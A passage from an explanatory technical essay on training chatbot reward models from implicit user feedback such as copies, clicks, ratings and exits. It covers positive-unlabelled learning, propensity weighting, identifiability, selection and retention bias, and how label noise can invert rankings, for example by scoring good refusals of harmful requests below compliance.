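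The size of this tradeoff depends partly on how the relations are defined. In 62% of the false negatives, the database held the relation *subclass of*, which Christodoulopoulos and Mittal regard as different from the target relation *instance of*. Without those cases, the false negatives would fall to about 15%. The same method on Wikidata, a public database, gave about 1% false positives and 5% false negatives.

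A developer could make a similar trade by labeling a copied response positive only if the user did not then ask for a correction. The positive labels would be more accurate, but more good responses would be labeled zero. This helps only if training does not treat the zeros as bad responses.

### Treating silence as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning drops the closed-world assumption. It treats Y = 1 as a known positive and Y = 0 as an item that could be either positive or negative. Because the training data contain no known negatives, the method must rely on something else, usually an assumption about how the known positives were identified.

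Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. For a log, this means that the action propensity is a constant c, the same for every response:

P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, X) = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1) = c.

Since the copy rate is preference times propensity, it follows that

P(Y* = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) / c.

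A developer can therefore train an ordinary classifier to separate copied from uncopied responses, then divide its output by c. Ranking does not require the division because c, like exits that are equally likely after every response, lowers all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

The formula also implies that no response can have a copy rate above c, because that would mean more than 100% of users liked it.

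To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over labelled positives that it did not see in training. In an artificial example where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.193 from only 20 labelled points. Their derivation assumes that the features of a labelled item determine its class. This is reasonable for their main application, deciding which proteins belong in a specialised database, but less so for chatbot responses, because an answer that one user likes may leave another dissatisfied. Suppose each response satisfies 60% of users, and half of those satisfied users copy it. The copy rate is then 0.30 for every response, so the estimate of c is also 0.30, when the correct value is 0.50. The corrected satisfaction rate comes out as 100% instead of 60%.

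### Factual questions and open chat

The assumption of a constant propensity is doubtful for copying. Suppose a chatbot handles equal numbers of factual questions and open-ended chats, and 60% of users are satisfied with its responses in both. Suppose also that satisfied users copy half of the factual answers, to paste into a document, but only 5% of the chat responses.

| | Factual questions | Open chat |
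|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfied users who copy | 50% | 5% |
| Copy rate in the log | 30% | 3% |
| Copy rate divided by the average propensity, 27.5% | 109% | 11% |
| Satisfied users among those who did not copy | 43% | 59% |

A reward model trained on copies would score the factual answers ten times higher, although users like both kinds equally. Dividing by the average propensity keeps the ten-to-one ratio and produces an impossible value, 109%. A developer could notice this error because the value exceeds the maximum allowed by Elkan and Noto's formula. But a developer who used the highest copy rate, 30%, as c would get 100% and 10%, with no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

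The last row shows that 43% of the factual answers nobody copied still satisfied the user, so a missing copy lowers the estimated chance of satisfaction from 60% to 43%. In open chat, it lowers the estimate only to 59%, so silence is almost no evidence about the quality of the response. By comparison, the absence of a Freebase relation was correct about nine times out of ten in Min and colleagues' samples.

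### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues designed their method, ImplicitRM, for propensities that vary between responses. It sorts responses into the four combinations in their equation Y = Y* · T: positive-active, negative-active, positive-passive and negative-passive. "Active" means that the user is inclined to copy, and only the positive-active group has a copy in the log.

A language model with fixed weights converts each prompt and response into a vector. Two small networks take this vector as input. One estimates the preference p, the probability that the user likes the response, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user is inclined to act. Training repeats three steps.

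1. Place each copied response in the positive-active group. Divide each uncopied response among the other groups in proportion to (1 − p)t for negative-active, p(1 − t) for positive-passive and (1 − p)(1 − t) for negative-passive.
2. Train the preference network with a target of 1 for copied responses. For uncopied ones, the target is the positive-passive share.
3. Train the propensity network with a target of 1 for copied responses and the negative-active share for the rest.

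Suppose the current estimates for an uncopied response are p = 0.6 and t = 0.2. The three products are 0.08, 0.48 and 0.32, which sum to 0.88. The positive-passive share is therefore 0.48 / 0.88 ≈ 0.55, and the preference network is trained towards this value instead of the 0 that the naive method would use. After training, the preference network serves as the reward model.

Multiplying p by t assumes that, for a given prompt and response, a user's inclination to copy is independent of whether they like the response. This assumption does not fit very well when a user copies an answer because it is good.

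### Results on simulated copies

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated responses. The hidden judgement was a helpfulness score in HelpSteer, an overall score from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback and the severity of possible harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They labelled each response good or bad by splitting the scores at the median, simulated users copying some of the good responses, and trained on those simulated copies alone. They then tested the predictions against the original judgements. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those judgements that the predictions account for.

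| Dataset | Naive method | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

The naive method counts every uncopied response as bad. The best competing methods also work without this rule and come close to ImplicitRM, so most of the improvement over the naive method comes from dropping it. ImplicitRM had the lowest mean absolute error only on PKU-SafeRLHF.

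They also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, and another language model judged whether the responses were safe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a safety score of 0.838 when trained with the naive reward model and 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM.

Wang and colleagues removed one component of the method at a time to find out which mattered. One variant treats every uncopied response as not liked, and the other keeps the propensity network frozen. The variants scored 0.685 and 0.646 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which score belongs to which variant. In the text, 0.685 is the first variant's score, but the table marks that row as accounting for liked responses that were not copied. The drop reported in the text for freezing the propensity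 network is 12.8%, while the scores in the table correspond to drops of 13.0% and 17.9%. It is therefore unclear which component contributes more.

The variant with no hidden positives has no positive-passive group, so the target for every uncopied response is 0 and the preference network's loss is exactly the naive one. Its R² should then be close to the naive method's 0.554, but both variants scored well above that. Differences in tuning might explain the gap. If they don't, the experiment differed from what the paper describes.

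The simulation is a more serious limitation. Wang and colleagues set the probability of acting to 0.5^(1 − Y*), which is 1 for a good response and 0.5 for a bad one. They then hid or revealed copies at random until a chosen share of the good responses had one. As described, a good response's chance of getting a copy does not depend on its content, so the copied responses are a random sample of the good ones, as Elkan and Noto assumed. The test leaves out the contrast between factual questions and open chat that motivated ImplicitRM, so the results do not show that the method can handle it.

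The simulated actions were also common. Wang and colleagues raised the share of good responses that were copied from 0.1 to 0.9. As they did, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive method in R² on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10. Real signals can be far rarer. Han and colleagues found heart reactions on about 0.1% of Meta AI messages.

Finally, the simulation contains no false positives, because a bad response never gets a copy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could allow for accidental clicks. Deliberate copies of bad responses would need the same allowance. If e₁ is the chance of a copy from a user who likes the response and e₀ the chance from one who does not, the copy rate becomes

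P(Y = 1 | X) = p · e₁ + (1 − p) · e₀,

with three unknowns in place of two. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) studies positive-unlabelled learning with some false labels among the positives. It finds that such data do not in general determine the overall share of positives. The proposed solution is to choose the share that makes the positives and negatives as different from each other as possible, which is a convention and could be wrong for any particular log.

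### One product, two unknowns

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. Unbiased means that, on average, the loss equals the one computed from the true judgements. But anyone who knew the true probability that an uncopied response belonged to the positive-passive group would already know how likely the user was to have liked it. The theorem does not show whether training on a log will produce correct estimates of these probabilities.

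The log gives only the product of preference and propensity. If 12% of users copy a certain kind of response, this could mean that 60% like it and 20% of those copy it, or that 20% like it and 60% of those copy it. The table shows how ImplicitRM would divide an uncopied response among the groups in each case.

| Group | p = 0.6, t = 0.2 | p = 0.2, t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-active | 9% | 55% |
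| Positive-passive | 55% | 9% |
| Negative-passive | 36% | 36% |

Training leaves either pair of estimates unchanged because the preference network already outputs the average of its targets. With the first pair, the target is 1 for the 12% of responses that users copied and 0.55 for the other 88%, for an average of 0.6. With the second pair, the targets are 1 and 0.09, for an average of 0.2. More data would not show which pair is correct, because both predict the same copy rate.

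The two networks have the same architecture and inputs, and their training rules are symmetric. If they started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and both outputs would approach √0.12, or about 0.35. In practice they start with different weights, and something in the training determines which network ends up representing preference. ImplicitRM evidently reached a useful solution on the three datasets, but the theorem does not explain why.

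Few labels could mean that there are few positives or that each positive has a low chance, or propensity, of being labelled. This is an identifiability problem, because even unlimited data would not determine which explanation is correct. It affects positive-unlabelled learning in general, and the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) notes that it arises even when the propensity is constant.

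*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) studies this problem in medicine, where a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or not yet diagnosed. Weng and Engelhard point out that swapping the outcome model, which predicts who has the condition, with the propensity model, which predicts diagnosis, leaves the likelihood (how well the two fit the data) unchanged. They simulated 4,000 patients with four features, two that affected whether patients had the condition and two that affected how soon they were diagnosed. They report that a method using all four features for both models "completely fails". When they restricted the propensity model to the two features that affected diagnosis, the same method performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on the true labels.

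Both networks in ImplicitRM use the full prompt and response, like the version that failed. The two cases differ because the simulated diagnoses depended on the patients' features, while the simulated copies did not depend on the content of the responses. Copies in a real log would be more like the diagnoses.

### Separating liking from copying

The standard remedy is to restrict what the propensity can depend on. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) lets the propensity depend on only some of the features, while the classifier uses them all. A companion paper, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), groups the data by those features and treats the propensity as constant within each group. In the invented example, this would mean correcting factual questions and open chat separately. Dividing 30% by 50% and 3% by 5%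 gives the correct 60% for both.

The companion paper also requires each stratum to contain some items that are certain to be positive, because the strata alone do not supply the 50% and the 5%. In open chat, these items would be responses that practically every user likes, and their copy rate would be the propensity. One cannot find them by looking for the highest copy rate, because users may copy a recipe requested mid-chat more often than a comforting reply that everybody liked.

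A weaker goal is to rank responses to the same prompt. If the propensity depends only on the prompt q, it cancels in the ratio for two responses a and b:

P(Y = 1 | q, a) / P(Y = 1 | q, b) = P(Y* = 1 | q, a) / P(Y* = 1 | q, b).

The order is then correct even though the propensity is unknown, unless the responses differ in how convenient they are to copy, as a table and a paragraph might.

Restricting the form of the two functions also helps, but only partly. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) models preference and propensity with a logistic function each. The data then determine the two functions but not which is which. The paper resolves this by assuming that the function for the true class has the larger coefficients, meaning that the features affect the class more strongly than they affect labelling.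 For copying, the opposite may well be true. Whether a response contains code may predict a copy much better than anything in the text predicts satisfaction, and the assumption would then select the function for copyability as the measure of quality.

Search engines have the same problem with clicks. A user clicks on a result if they notice it and find it relevant, so the click rate is relevance times the probability of being noticed. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) gives an example with two rankings of four documents, in which A and B swap the first two positions and C and D swap the last two. Even if we know the exact click rates and users always notice the top position, we can learn only that A has a relevance of 0.9, B has 0.8, and C is twice as relevant as D. C's relevance could be 1.0, above A's, or 0.5, well below it, depending on how often users look at the third position.

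*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a general test. The test uses a graph with a point for each condition that affects noticing, such as a position on the page. Two points are connected if some item with the same features has appeared under both conditions. The data determine relevance, up to a common scale, exactly when the whole graph is connected. In the example, positions one and two are connected and so are three and four, but nothing connects the two pairs. Moving one document from the top pair to the bottom pair would connect them. If every item has its own condition, a model can assign all items the same relevance and attribute every difference in clicks to the conditions.

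A chatbot developer could run a comparable experiment by showing the same responses with a large copy button to some users and a small one to others. This would measure the effect of the button, but not how much a response's content affects copying, because the content is the same in both conditions. With either button, a response that is twice as easy to copy and half as likely to please would have the same copy rate as one that is half as easy to copy and twice as likely to please.

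Separating the two requires direct evidence about users' judgements. Min and colleagues learned what a missing Freebase entry meant by reading 200 groups of sentences, and a developer could ask users about 200 uncopied responses of each kind. In the invented example, users would judge about 43% of the factual answers and 59% of the chat responses satisfactory, each with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Including the copied responses, the overall satisfaction rate would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.43 ≈ 0.60 for factual answers and 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.59 ≈ 0.60 for chat. These estimates assume that the users who answer resemble those who do not.

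## Selection: which responses and users enter the log

If a user sees a response and does not copy it, the log still has an entry to interpret. But the log contains no responses that the chatbot never wrote and no reactions from people who had already stopped using it. It does include responses that nobody read, though their labels are weak evidence of quality.

For a user u, a prompt x and a response y, the assumption that the log represents the cases in later use is

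P_log(u, x, y) = P_use(u, x, y).

A reward model can tolerate some departures from this. If a kind of response is merely rarer in the log than in later use, a flexible model with enough data can still learn to score it. If that kind of response is missing, the model has to guess from others. A change in users causes a different problem, because the model learns the average judgement of whoever is in the log:

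P_log(Y* = 1 | x, y) = Σ_u P_log(u | x, y) · P(Y* = 1 | u, x, y).

With different users, the correct score for the same response would be different.

### Famous people and common relations

Databases cover famous people and common relations best, which skews the training data for relation extraction. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, measured this effect in DocRED, a collection of 5,053 Wikipedia documents. DocRED's creators had used the Wikidata database and an existing extractor to propose relations, then asked annotators to delete the wrong ones and add missing ones.

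Huang and colleagues had two experts label 96 of the documents from scratch, checking every pair of entities. The experts found 3,308 relation instances. Only 1,167 of these came from the proposals, and the original annotators had added 47 more. Relations among Wikidata's 100 most used properties made up 56.5% of the accepted proposals but 48.8% of the experts' list. The proposals also over-represented entities that appear often in Wikidata.

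Extractors trained on DocRED had the same bias. The best of five found 59.1% of the relations in the original labels but only 29.5% of those in the experts' labels. All five were almost twice as likely to find instances of popular relations as of unpopular ones, and the gap was as large for the best extractor as for the simplest. Huang and colleagues attribute this to missing facts that served as negative examples in training, so the harm from selection here came through false negatives.

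A group with more training examples does not always get better results. *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Relation Extraction* applied distant supervision to Wikipedia, where articles about women mention marriage more often, relative to other facts, than articles about men do. Yet a standard extractor recognised marriages more reliably for men, according to the survey *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022). Of three remedies, only cutting the training data to equal numbers of men and women narrowed the gap without making the extractor less accurate.

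### Looking before clicking

Search engines have a more direct selection problem, because users cannot judge results they never look at. Joachims, Granka and colleagues studied this in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005) by tracking students' eyes while they searched Google. A longer account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), reports usable recordings from 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second.

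The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first much more often. They mostly read down the page. Before clicking the top result, they had looked at the second result 57% of the time and the fifth only 9% of the time.

In the second phase, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. On the swapped pages where human judges considered the second result more relevant, students clicked only the top result 10 times and only the second 7 times. On the reversed pages, students clicked further down but chose less relevant results on average. Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks depend on position because users look at the top results first and trust the search engine's order.

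Comparing results on the same page avoids part of this problem, but it requires several results on the screen at once. When a student skipped one result and clicked a lower one, the judges agreed that the lower one was better 80.8% of the time, not far below the judges' 89.5% rate of agreement with each other.

The examination model is the rule that a click requires both looking at a result and finding it relevant. In its simplest form, the chance of looking depends only on the result's position k:

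P(click) = P(look | k) · P(relevant).

Position bias is users' tendency to click less on results lower on the page. The model leaves out trust in the search engine, which would make users more likely to click a top result even after looking at both it and a lower one.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use the examination model to correct the training data. Let r be 1 if a result is relevant to the user and 0 otherwise, let o be 1 if the user looks at it and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of looking, which they call the propensity. For a click c,

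c = o · r

E[c / p] = r · E[o] / p

E[c / p] = r · p / p = r.

Dividing each click by its propensity, which is called inverse propensity weighting, therefore gives the relevance on average. In effect, each click at a position where few users look also counts for the clicks that other users would have made if they had looked. Here is an invented example with two results, each shown 1,000 times.

| | Result at position 1 | Result at position 5 |
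|---|---|---|
| Users who look at it | 100% | 20% |
| Users who would find it relevant | 30% | 60% |
| Clicks | 300 | 120 |
| Clicks divided by propensity | 300 | 600 |

The worse result gets more raw clicks, and weighting corrects the order. Weighting also magnifies chance variation, because each click at position 5 counts five times. The standard error is about 14 for the weighted total of 300 and about 51 for the weighted total of 600.

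The method has two main conditions. Developers must know the propensities, at least relative to one another, and every relevant result must have a propensity above zero, which is called the overlap condition. If users never look at position 30, a relevant result there gets no clicks, and weighting cannot correct for that. The propensities must also depend only on information in the log. For example, if unhurried users look further down the page and hurried users want different results, weights based on position alone will be wrong.

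To estimate the propensities, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel swapped the top result with one at a random position for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles. A result's click rate at its new position, divided by its rate at the top, estimates the relative propensity of that position. The lowest estimate was about 0.12. They then trained one ranker on weighted clicks and another on raw clicks, and mixed the two rankers' results on the live page to see which ranker's results users clicked. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

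In their simulations, the ranker trained on raw clicks barely improved with more data, but the weighted ranker performed almost as well as one trained on complete human ratings. When clicks were scarce, the weighted ranker did worse than the raw one, and setting a minimum propensity reduced this gap.

### A test on Baidu's search log

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reported less encouraging results from a larger test, using data drawn from a log of 1.2 billion search sessions on the Chinese search engine Baidu. Position bias was strong, and four ways of estimating it broadly agreed. Correcting for it made click predictions more accurate but did not consistently improve rankings when measured against experts' ratings of the documents.

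The table shows their DCG@10 results for language models trained from scratch. DCG@10 is higher when relevant documents are near the top, and a random order scores about 6.69.

| Correction for position | Trained on single documents | Trained on whole lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25 | 8.48 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 6.30 | 7.45 |
| Position effect learned along with relevance | 7.46 | 7.80 |

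The last row covers two methods, one for each column. Training on whole lists helped much more than any correction, and inverse propensity weighting lowered the score in both columns. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, also ranked documents better than the smaller models trained on clicks.

Several explanations are possible. The training data covered only documents that Baidu had placed in its top ten, while the experts rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates. Weights for positions one to ten add no information about documents that never reached those positions. Users and experts may also disagree about what is relevant. The data do not show which explanation is correct, and Hager and colleagues caution that the results apply only to this dataset.

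The quality of the old ranking can matter too. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) studied models that learn position effects and relevance together. They found that the old ranking causes no bias if the model describes users' behaviour correctly, but can make bias worse if the model's errors are related to where documents appeared. They also showed that having similar documents in different positions can largely replace swapping the same document between positions, provided that relevance changes smoothly with the documents' features. This is relevant to chatbots because they seldom give the same response twice.

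### Responses that the old model never wrote

Position bias is a smaller problem for chatbots than for search because a chatbot usually shows one response. But users may not read all of it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the gaze of 59 paid workers through their webcams. The workers paid most attention to the early part of a response, although the page layout affected exactly where they looked, and some barely read the responses. A user may therefore copy a response without noticing an error in its last paragraph. Ordinary users may read less than these workers, who had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate the responses.

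The larger difference is in what the propensity stands for. In search, it is the probability that a user looks at a result. For a new chatbot policy, the relevant propensity is the probability that the old policy would have written the response. Write π₀(y | x) for this probability and π(y | x) for the new policy's. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well the new policy would do from the old policy's log, by giving each logged response the weight π / π₀:

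Σ_y π₀(y | x) · [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] · P(Y = 1 | x, y) = Σ_y π(y | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, y).

The right-hand side is the average label that the new policy would get if the same users reacted in the same way. The overlap condition requires π₀ to be above zero wherever π is. A logging policy that always writes its most probable response gives every other response zero probability, so the condition fails if the new policy can write any of them. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) handles the equivalent problem in search and shopping by using the variation in which items users click, but this method requires a list of items.

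Most chatbots choose words partly at random, so many responses have a propensity that is tiny but not zero, which in practice is little better than zero. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and parts of words that make it up. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable than the old one did, the response's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and if it makes each 5% less probable, the weight is about 0.00004. A few responses then dominate the estimate, and most of what the new policy would write is not in the log.

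*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested ways of ranking five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 provided the reference judgements. Weighting the logged responses ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. Generating new responses from each policy and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time.

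Landesberg and Narayan had expected to fix the weighting method by making the weights less extreme. This kept a few responses from dominating, but the rankings did not improve because the old log contained too few responses of the kind the new policies write. For each policy, they marked out the region containing 90% of its own responses. For policies that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in that region. They recommend at least 70%, which only near-copies of the old policy reached.

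Weighting is more practical when a policy has only a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) compares policies that choose a tool and a style for each turn, instead of treating every possible text as a separate action. At most 0.29% of the weights reached the upper limit of 50. A developer could use this approach to test whether a chatbot should give shorter answers, but not whether one particular answer is better than another.

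### Checking with new responses

A reward model has the same gap in coverage, but the gap is less obvious because the model scores any text. The score's reliability depends on how similar the text is to responses in the log. Landesberg and Narayan included a deliberately unhelpful policy among their five. Their judge, calibrated on the ordinary policy's responses, overestimated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on average.

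Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, try to repair the gap by matching responses according to their meaning. An automated judge scores the new policy's responses, and human labels on old responses show how far off the judge is:

estimate = average judge score on new responses + Σᵢ wᵢ (human scoreᵢ − judge scoreᵢ).

The weights wᵢ are larger for old responses that are close in meaning to the new ones, so the method does not need the probability of any response. In the paper's experiments, it was more accurate than weighting by probability. The method assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on similar responses. This could fail for two solutions to a maths problem that differ only in the final number, since they would be rated as close in meaning but should get opposite judgements.

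The more reliable fix is to collect some new labels. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider services where users choose between models. Someone who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate it more generously, so the model's ratings in the log are higher than they would be across all users. They prove that a small experiment assigning models at random, combined with new responses from each model to stored prompts, is enough to estimate how good each model is. The log is not needed for this, but it can make the estimates more precise.

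The proof still requires overlap, meaning that the new responses must be of a kind that the experiment covered. It also applies only to single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's earlier reactions affect what the model writes next. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (2026) recommends a similar remedy for recommendation systems, which is to serve a small share of users with the new system and log what happens.

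### Who gives feedback

The users in a log can be as unrepresentative as the responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that over nine weeks, users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, notes that users may be more likely to rate a response that was especially helpful or bad.

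Thumbs ratings may miss the worst responses. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) presented people with scenarios in which an AI product had gone wrong. When the problem seemed serious, such as potentially harmful output, some people skipped the thumbs-down button and looked for another way to report it. Training only on thumbs ratings would leave out those reports.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe a deployed chatbot whose ratings were 34% positive and whose estimated satisfaction rate after correction was 83%. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones.

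Their own method groups conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction in each group, and weights the groups by their share of all conversations. They tested it by simulating biased ratings on a public dataset. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The corrected estimates were off by 4 to 13 points with rough outside knowledge of how often users rate good and bad responses, and by 22 to 33 points without it. Grouping by topic is therefore not enough when satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic give ratings at different rates.

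Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can learn this from how often each rating arrives. But these rates are as ambiguous as copy rates, since many thumbs-down could mean either that many users are dissatisfied or that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating.

Labels based on exits do not require anyone to press a button, but they favour heavy users. Based on conversation lengths on Chai's app, the 12 longest of every 1,000 conversations contained over 6,000 messages in total, while the shortest 500 contained at most 5,000. If every response has equal weight, a reward model learns more from the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours than from half of all conversations. Giving each user equal weight would correct this, but the model would then rely more on people about whom the log has little information.

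### Who has left

Users who dislike a service tend to leave it and stop supplying labels. In a simple model from *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024), if F users of some type join each period and each user of that type has a probability d of leaving each period, their number settles at F / d, where as many leave as join.

Suppose 100 experts and 100 beginners join a chatbot service every week, and 10% of the experts and 25% of the beginners leave each week. The service eventually levels off at 1,000 experts and 400 beginners. If everyone is equally active, experts then supply 71% of the log, although they are only half of new users. The table shows how this could affect two responses to the same question.

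| | Experts | Beginners | Everyone who joins | Users in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with a terse answer | 80% | 30% | 55% | 66% |
| Satisfied with a step-by-step answer | 50% | 70% | 60% | 56% |

People who join prefer the step-by-step answer on average, but a reward model trained on the log would score the terse one higher, even if every label were correct. More data from the same log would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

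Services can lose some kinds of users much faster than others. *Stay or Stray* (2026) found in the logs of a commercial music platform that close to half of the users who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The remaining users therefore have more mainstream tastes, though this does not show that poor recommendations drove the others away.

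In the invented example, a developer who knows how many people of each type join could weight beginners by 1.75 and experts by 0.7, which restores the correct 60% and 55%. This works only if the beginners who stayed have the same preferences as those who left. If terse answers made beginners leave, those who stayed probably minded them least. Chai's thirty-day retention tests avoid this problem because they also count the users who leave. Such a test can show that one chatbot loses more users than another, but not which responses those users disliked.

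## Random and systematic label errors

A common defence of distant supervision is that with enough data the errors cancel out. This relies on the fourth assumption, that the errors are unrelated to the content of a response. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017), in *False Positive and Cross-relation Signals in Distant Supervision Data*, note that researchers in relation extraction often assume that errors cancel out, and they question it. Logs can supply very large amounts of data, and at Chai each tenfold increase in training examples did make conversations longer.

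### Three models of label noise

Two probabilities describe the errors for a response x. One is the chance that a good response gets a negative label, and the other is the chance that a bad response gets a positive one:

a(x) = P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, x)

b(x) = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, x).

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, distinguish three models of noise by what the errors may depend on.

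| Model | Error rates | Example in a log |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | a = b, the same for every response | A software fault flips 5% of all labels |
| Class-conditional | a and b may differ, but each is the same for every response | Users leave 75% of good responses uncopied and copy 2% of bad ones, whatever the content |
| Instance-dependent | a(x) and b(x) vary with the response | Users leave good advice uncopied more often than good code |

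Each model includes the one above it as a special case. Elkan and Noto assume a constant action propensity c, which is class-conditional noise with a = 1 − c and b = 0.

### Constant error rates

Let p(x) = P(Y* = 1 | x) be the probability that response x is good. A positive label can come about in two ways: the response is good and keeps its correct label, or it is bad and gets a wrong one. If a and b are constant, then

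P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − a) p(x) + b (1 − p(x))

P(Y = 1 | x) = b + (1 − a − b) p(x).

For two responses x₁ and x₂, b cancels out of the difference:

P(Y = 1 | x₁) − P(Y = 1 | x₂) = (1 − a − b) (p(x₁) − p(x₂)).

As long as a + b is below 1, the better response is also more likely to get a positive label, so a reward model trained on enough of these labels ranks the two correctly. If a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information, and if it is above 1, they reverse the ranking.

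Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a related result about classification. Under class-conditional noise, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its cutoff. Instead of calling a response good when p(x) is above 1/2, it does so when p(x) is above

(1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose users copy a quarter of good responses and no bad ones. Even a response that is certain to be good then has only a 25% chance of being copied, so a classifier trained on these copies with the usual 50% cutoff would call every response bad. Its scores would still put the responses in the right order. Natarajan and colleagues showed that weighting errors on positive and negative labels differently restores the correct cutoff. Developers can tune the weight on held-out data without knowing the label error rates.

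Constant noise shrinks the gap between responses, but more data can compensate. With a = b = 0.3, the gap is 40% of its true size, and detecting it takes roughly six times as many labels.

Experiments on reward models have given broadly similar results. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two models, with 86 million and two billion parameters, on a public set of human comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% swapped. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank faster. It halved in the smaller model when 16% of the labels were wrong, and in the larger one when 33% were.

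*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar results for an eight-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two responses, was 0.804 when 25% of its labels were randomised, which was still competitive with a model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell to 0.532, close to chance, when all the labels were random. Systematic shifts in the labels made almost no difference, so a systematic error can be harmless if it affects all responses alike.

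### Refusals that users reject

Suppose users ask a chatbot for help with things it should not help with, such as getting into someone else's email account, and it sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. Suppose also that 90% of the refusals are good, and the rest are rude or confusing. Of the compliant answers, 30% are good because they are useful without doing harm. Users resent being refused, so they reject 80% of the good refusals but only 10% of the good compliant answers.

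| | Refusals | Compliant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses, p | 90% | 30% |
| Good responses with a negative label, a | 80% | 10% |
| Bad responses with a positive label, b | 10% | 10% |
| Responses with a positive label | 19% | 34% |

In the last row, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19 for refusals and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 for compliant answers. The refusals are three times as likely to be good, but a reward model trained on these labels would score them lower.

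The order might be right by luck in a small log. With ten examples of each kind, the refusals would have more positive labels about 15% of the time. With 100 of each, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

Correcting for the average error rates does not help either. If the log contains equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers, users reject 62.5% of the good responses overall. Solving the formula for p with a = 0.625 and b = 0.1 gives 33% for refusals and 87% for compliant answers. Applying any single pair of rates with a + b below 1 to both kinds of response leaves their order unchanged.

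With the other numbers unchanged, the reversal occurs only if users reject more than 63% of good refusals, which is a high error rate. The evidence on whether real users reject that many varies by signal.

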